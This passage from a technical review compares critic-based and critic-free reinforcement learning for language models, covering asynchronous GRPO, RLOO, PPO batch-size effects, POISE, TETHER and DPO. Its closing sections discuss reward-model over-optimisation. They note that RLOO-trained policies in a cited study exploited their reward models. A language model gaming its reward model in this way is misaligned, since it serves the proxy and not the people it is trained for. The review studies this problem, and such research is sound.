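With verifiable rewards, the results conflict. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) compared synchronous training with two levels of asynchrony on an 8-billion-parameter model and found almost no difference in maths accuracy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed to reuse older responses matched or beat critic-free GRPO on maths and code with far fewer samples. But Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, saw runs improve, then abruptly lose their gains.

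Learning rates may explain some of the conflict. Song and colleagues copied the latest weights to the generating model only every S updates and did not correct for staleness. With 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models, the largest stable learning rate they tested was 2 × 10⁻⁷ for S = 8 and half that for S = 16. Stability depends roughly on the product of delay and learning rate, because together they determine how far the policy has moved since it generated the responses.

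A lower learning rate can also postpone the collapse without preventing it. The unstable runs collapsed after 32 updates at a rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, regardless of S. A short test can therefore make an unstable setting look safe. Developers who halve the learning rate to allow twice the delay may also need more updates, and so more rollouts, to make the same progress.

SAO combines asynchronous training with a critic, so each rollout can enter training as soon as it is finished. A long rollout may contain text from several versions of the policy, and keeping every version to compute exact ratios would be impractical. Hou and colleagues therefore record each token's probability when the policy writes it. They ignore any token whose ratio of current to recorded probability is outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in the maths runs). PPO's clipping would still use the tokens whose ratio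 had moved in the wrong direction.

Hou and colleagues update the critic twice for every policy update so that it keeps up with the changing policy. With only one critic update, accuracy on BeyondAIME, a set of hard maths problems, fell from 74.8% to 69.8%. When the critic was replaced with the average of each prompt's last eight rewards, accuracy fell to 55.3%. They also freeze the critic's attention layers, which had made its training unstable, and calculate advantages only over tokens the policy generated, not tool outputs.

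SAO trained stably for about 1,000 steps, whereas VAPO's original method collapsed after about 90 in the same asynchronous set-up. SAO was also used to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter open model. Hou and colleagues show that a critic can work with stale rollouts, but they didn't compare SAO with a synchronous run, so they don't show how much staleness reduces quality. They also caution that the results may not apply to RLHF without agents, where rollouts are shorter and waiting for the slowest one wastes less time.

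## When does it pay to drop the critic, or the whole RL loop?

A critic as large as the policy takes up 44% of the memory for PPO's models, and its value estimates are often wrong for long responses. Developers can drop the critic and compute the baseline from the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. They can also skip rollouts and train the policy directly on preference pairs. Either choice saves a lot of computation, but neither corrects errors in the preference data.

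### Baselines without a critic

ReMax takes its baseline from one extra response per prompt. As *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, the policy writes this "greedy" response by choosing the most likely token at every step. The advantage of an ordinary, randomly sampled response y is then

A = r(y) − r(greedy response).

RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) needs no extra response. REINFORCE is the most basic policy-gradient method, which multiplies the gradient for a whole response by its reward minus a baseline. RLOO samples k responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

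A_i = r_i − (sum of the other scores) / (k − 1).

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each response with the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose four responses score 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The last three average 0.33, so the first response's RLOO advantage is 1 − 0.33, or 0.67. The whole group has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.354, so the first response's GRPO advantage is (1 − 0.5)/0.354, or 1.41.

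| Score | ReMax, if the greedy response scores 0.5 | RLOO | GRPO without the division | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.5 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RLOO leaves out a response's own score because a baseline that depends on the response being scored can bias the gradient. GRPO's mean includes that score, but *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that the bias is harmless because it only multiplies every advantage by (k − 1)/k, here reducing it from 0.67 to 0.5.

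Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. If the four scores were 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.50, the first response's RLOO advantage would fall to 0.013, but its GRPO advantage would still be 1.41. This hardly matters with pass-or-fail rewards. In a group of 16 with mixed results, the standard deviation lies between 0.24 and 0.5, so the division weights one prompt at most about twice as heavily as another. A learned reward model gives graded scores, whose standard deviation can be close to zero. GRPO can then give as much weight to a prompt where the scores differ only by noise as to one where they reflect real differences in quality. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

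All these methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so they can't credit good steps separately from bad ones. RLOO and GRPO also get no training signal from a group in which every response gets the same score.

### Why critics fell out of favour

The early case for ReMax and RLOO in language models came from RLHF with learned reward models, although the RLOO estimator dates from 2019. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ReMax* that PPO is more sophisticated than language models need, because RLHF generates responses quickly, gives one reward for a whole response, and has no randomness outside the policy. ReMax used about half as much memory as PPO, which is close to the saving expected from the critic's share of the model state.

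In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) report that simple REINFORCE-style training beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, across Llama and Pythia models and two preference datasets. RLOO also beat both PPO and DPO on every combination of model and dataset. Their explanation is that PPO was built for policies that start out acting almost at random, whose gradients are so noisy that reducing the noise justifies the bias a critic adds. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so there is less noise to remove.

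They tested this by varying λ, which controls how much PPO's advantages rely on the critic's predictions at later tokens. The reward was highest with λ at 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline, and fell steadily as λ dropped to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping also mattered little, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

The λ result may depend on which values the researchers tried. In an experiment with responses of up to 8,192 tokens, Venkatraman and colleagues found that lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly improved training. At that value, the final reward still has about 40% of its weight at the first token, compared with almost none at 0.95. Comparing only 1 and 0.95 can therefore make the critic's predictions look useless when relying on them much more lightly would have helped.

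DeepSeek's success with GRPO on reasoning problems changed common practice more than either RLHF paper did. Yang and colleagues find that critic-free methods now dominate, although some researchers favour critics for long tasks.

### Small batches favour PPO

In 2026, a team at Scale AI published *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, the most thorough comparison of the two approaches. It covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. The team argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because each used a single batch size.

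Their account concerns the direction of the gradient, because common optimisers such as AdamW largely ignore its length. Each method has an alignment c, the cosine of the angle between its average gradient and the true one. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way. Each method also has a noise scale ν, described in the previous section. For a batch of B rollouts, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is roughly

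c / √(1 + ν/B).

More rollouts shrink ν/B but can't raise the result above c. A critic lowers the noise, but it also lowers c if PPO relies on its predictions and they are wrong. In the invented example below, PPO has an alignment c of 0.8 and a noise scale ν of 100, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 1,000.

| Rollouts per batch | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
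| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The team checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged figure run, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million rollouts. The median prediction error was 0.015 or less. On the running task, PPO always had the lower alignment, and it had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons.

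Training results followed the same pattern. At the largest batch size tested, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons on the control tasks. The more a PPO variant relied on its critic, the smaller the batch size at which GRPO overtook it. Longer episodes raised that batch size. On the pendulum task, GRPO overtook the PPO variant that relied most on its critic at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, and at 65,536 when they had 200.

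The language-model runs used a 3-billion-parameter model for maths problems and a 4-billion-parameter model for tasks in a computer terminal. The table shows average test scores. The PPO scores are for the variant in which the final reward keeps about 14% of its weight at the first token.

| Task | Rollouts per batch | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
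| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

On terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per batch did about as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours to GRPO's 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched the PPO variants with 18% to 29% less compute. These figures exclude about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the terminal PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to the 91-hour run gives a total of about 141 GPU-hours, still well under half of GRPO's 342.

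Three limitations make the terminal results tentative. The team trained each version only once. Every run had 200 updates, so the comparison doesn't show whether GRPO could have caught up by making more updates with small batches. PPO's critic also had access to the tests used to grade each task, which were hidden from the policy. In maths, hiding the reference answer and solution from the critic changed accuracy by at most 0.9 points, but the team didn't repeat that check on terminal tasks.

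The main limitation for RLHF is that every language-model run used a verifiable reward and no KL penalty. Chat responses are usually much shorter than terminal sessions, so if the team's explanation is right, a group baseline should match the critic at a smaller batch size. That would fit the early success of RLOO, but it is an extrapolation. A learned reward model also gives graded scores instead of a pass or fail, which may make the gradient more or less noisy.

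### More prompts or more responses

In the terminal runs, GRPO sampled 16 rollouts per task, so a batch of 128 rollouts covered only eight tasks, while PPO's batch covered 128. Part of PPO's lead at small batch sizes may therefore come from training on more tasks per batch rather than from the critic.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, work out the cost of repeating prompts. If a batch of B rollouts has m responses to each prompt, the variance of its gradient is

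(W + m · D) / B,

where W is the variance among responses to the same prompt and D is the variance between prompts. Suppose that D is a fifth of W. Eight responses per prompt then give 2.2 times the variance of one response per prompt, and two responses give 1.2 times. The formula assumes an equally good baseline in each case, which is exactly what small groups lack. GRPO has to choose between an accurate baseline and a varied batch.

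The POISE method uses a linear model to predict the baseline, which is the average reward for a prompt. The model's inputs are the policy's hidden states at the end of the prompt and at the end of the reasoning, along with how uncertain the policy was about its tokens. The policy computes these numbers anyway, so the prediction takes very little extra compute.

Using a response's own hidden states to set its baseline can bias the gradient, which is also why RLOO leaves a response's own score out of its baseline. POISE therefore samples two responses to each prompt and uses the hidden states from one to set the baseline for the other. On maths problems, the full method averaged 50.1%, and PPO with a critic as large as the policy averaged 49.3%. A version of POISE that sampled one response per prompt and set the baseline from that response's own states averaged 40.7%.

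Across 17 benchmarks in several fields, POISE averaged 58.1% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Under the same compute budget, DAPO, a refined form of GRPO, averaged 56.8% with eight responses per prompt. RLOO averaged 56.4% with only two responses per prompt, and it scored slightly higher than DAPO with an OLMo model. A very rough baseline can therefore be good enough if the batch contains many different prompts.

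Choi and colleagues trained only on verifiable rewards. They leave open whether hidden states can also predict the noisier scores of judges and rubrics, as RLHF would require.

### Better critics

The case against critics also weakens if their failures come from fixable details of the training code. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, looked for such details by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve. A sound method should learn to solve nearly all of this small set, so a failure points to the method rather than the model.

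Ordinary PPO collapsed, partly because its clipping rule limits the relative change in a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. Limiting the absolute change instead kept training stable with λ at 1. Lowering λ to 0.99 made it unstable again because the critic's errors then entered the policy's advantages.

Part of the trouble was that the critic could predict impossible rewards. The reward was always 0 or 1, but nothing kept the predictions in that range. Qi's team passed the critic's raw output z through

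V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · (1/2 + arctan(z)/π),

which always lies between the lowest and highest possible reward. They also trained the critic on actual final rewards, as VC-PPO does, and stopped rescaling the advantages in each batch, which Kutalev and Markoff had found harmful once the reward stopped rising.

With these changes and a λ that depends on response length, PPO needed only one response per prompt. It beat Dr. GRPO, which used 16 responses per prompt, on a larger maths dataset with the same total number of rollouts. With two 30-billion-parameter models, it was ahead on one and level on the other. The comparison leaves out the critic's memory and computation, so it doesn't show which method uses fewer resources overall.

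One of their experiments, in which a language-model judge scored answers to open-ended prompts against a written rubric, comes closer to RLHF. The improved critic learned faster than the group baseline, but the baseline eventually caught up. The method assumes a known range of rewards, so the raw scores of a Bradley-Terry reward model, which are unbounded, would first need to be mapped to one. The sigmoid reward of Fu and colleagues, which lies between 0 and 1, would suit this.

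Venkatraman and colleagues give the critic information that the policy doesn't get. In Sudoku, for example, an ordinary critic has to work out much of the puzzle to judge whether a half-filled grid can still succeed, while a critic given the solution only has to compare the two grids. The gradient stays unbiased as long as the extra information doesn't depend on what the policy writes next.

With 4-billion-parameter models, training with these privileged critics produced more reward than training with ordinary ones in all four experiments, most clearly on Sudoku. In a task about predicting what programs do, the critic was given the other three responses in the group and their scores instead of a reference answer, and it still beat the group average. Most RLHF prompts have no reference answer, but a critic could use other responses and their reward-model scores in the same way.

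The same paper proposes a compromise called TETHER, whose baseline is

(1 − ρ) · (average of the other responses) + ρ · (critic's prediction).

The weight ρ starts at 0, and after each batch the code moves it towards the value that would have best predicted the rewards. If the other responses' rewards average 0.33, the critic predicts 0.6 and ρ is 0.5, the baseline is 0.47. TETHER beat an ordinary critic on all four tasks tested. Compared with the group average alone, it did better on two tasks, tied on one and did worse on Sudoku. It is a cautious way to add a critic to a working GRPO run, but it doesn't reduce compute or memory, since it needs both the critic and the group.

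*EasyPPO* (2026) traces some of the instability of critics to how training handles responses that exceed the length limit, and to rewards that are much noisier for some rollouts than for others. Critics now look more useful than they did in 2024, mainly where each rollout takes a lot of compute. For short chat responses, where a developer can run large batches, the evidence gives little reason to train one.

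### Removing the loop

Direct preference optimisation removes the critic, the reward model and the rollouts together. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, π*, for which an earlier section derived

r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

This expresses a response's reward in terms of the policy that would be optimal for it. Z is hard to compute, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. The probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B becomes

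σ(β · log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β · log(π(B)/π_ref(B))).

The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of this probability for the answer the labeller chose. Training the policy on it is like training a reward model, except that the policy's own probabilities supply the scores. DPO therefore needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning.

In the earlier 7-billion-parameter example, DPO needs 126 GB (112 GB for the policy and 14 GB for the reference model), half of PPO's 252 GB. If developers compute the reference probabilities beforehand, DPO needs only 112 GB, the same as ordinary fine-tuning. DPO takes about 56 billion operations per token, compared with 154 billion for PPO, and it avoids generating text one token at a time, which is slow.

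In exchange, the policy learns only from responses already collected. A small β also requires large changes to the policy. With β at 0.1, the policy must shift the odds between two answers by a factor of about 22,000 to match a 73% preference. If labellers always chose the same answer, the loss would keep falling however far the policy moved towards it.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

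In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that over-optimisation lowers quality even in methods with no reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

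For all three methods, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Policies with a loose KL constraint often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. They had not yet been trained on any pair twice, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the decline. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest was more resistant.

Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well. So did a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n law, so the good fit is little help in determining which law applies. Correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. The accuracy of the policy's implied rewards on preference pairs predicted quality no better than reward-model accuracy does in RLHF.

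Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the DPO loss, which constrains the policy too little because it compares only the answers in the dataset. A policy can satisfy it while giving most of its probability to answers that nobody has compared, as in the three-answer example from the section on KL penalties. They also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences. The probabilities of both sequences fell during training, and some sequences outside the data became much more likely. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model gives such a response a score, even if the score is wrong. DPO never samples the response, so nothing in training can lower its probability again.

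As described earlier, OLMo 3 7B used more heavy formatting during preference training, which suggests that newer models also pick up shallow habits at this stage.

Online DPO brings unfamiliar responses back into training and still needs no critic, but the reward model returns along with its errors.

### Does the optimiser change over-optimisation?

In theory, critics and group baselines should lead to similar over-optimisation, because a baseline that doesn't depend on the response being scored changes the noise in the gradient but not its average. ReMax, RLOO and PPO with λ at 1 therefore all push the policy towards the same high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts, and setting λ below 1 in PPO adds the critic's prediction errors, but neither makes the reward model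 more accurate.

A less noisy method may even start to over-optimise sooner. If one optimiser raises the proxy reward twice as fast as another, it will pass the peak in true quality in about half as many steps. Comparing the two at a fixed number of steps could then make the better optimiser look more prone to exploiting the reward model.

The experiments so far fit this view. Dropping the critic doesn't prevent exploitation, since the policies in the rent-seeking study were trained with RLOO and still exploited their reward models. RLOO's higher win rates over PPO don't show that it exploits the reward model less, because a policy can also win more often by learning more. The 2026 comparisons of critics and group baselines measured accuracy or reward, mostly on tasks with exact checks, so they don't show whether dropping the critic reduces exploitation of a learned reward model. Reward-Free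 Policy Optimization turned the critic into the reward, which gave the policy a new model to exploit.

IPO comes closest to being an exception. Rafailov and colleagues found it less prone to over-optimisation than DPO, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or none. Its loss is (x − 1)², where x is the difference in implied reward between the chosen and rejected answers. This loss is lowest when x is 1 and rises if the gap widens further, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. IPO policies also ended closer to the reference model than DPO policies at the same β, so some of their advantage may come from moving less, which a developer could also achieve by raising β in DPO or stopping it early.
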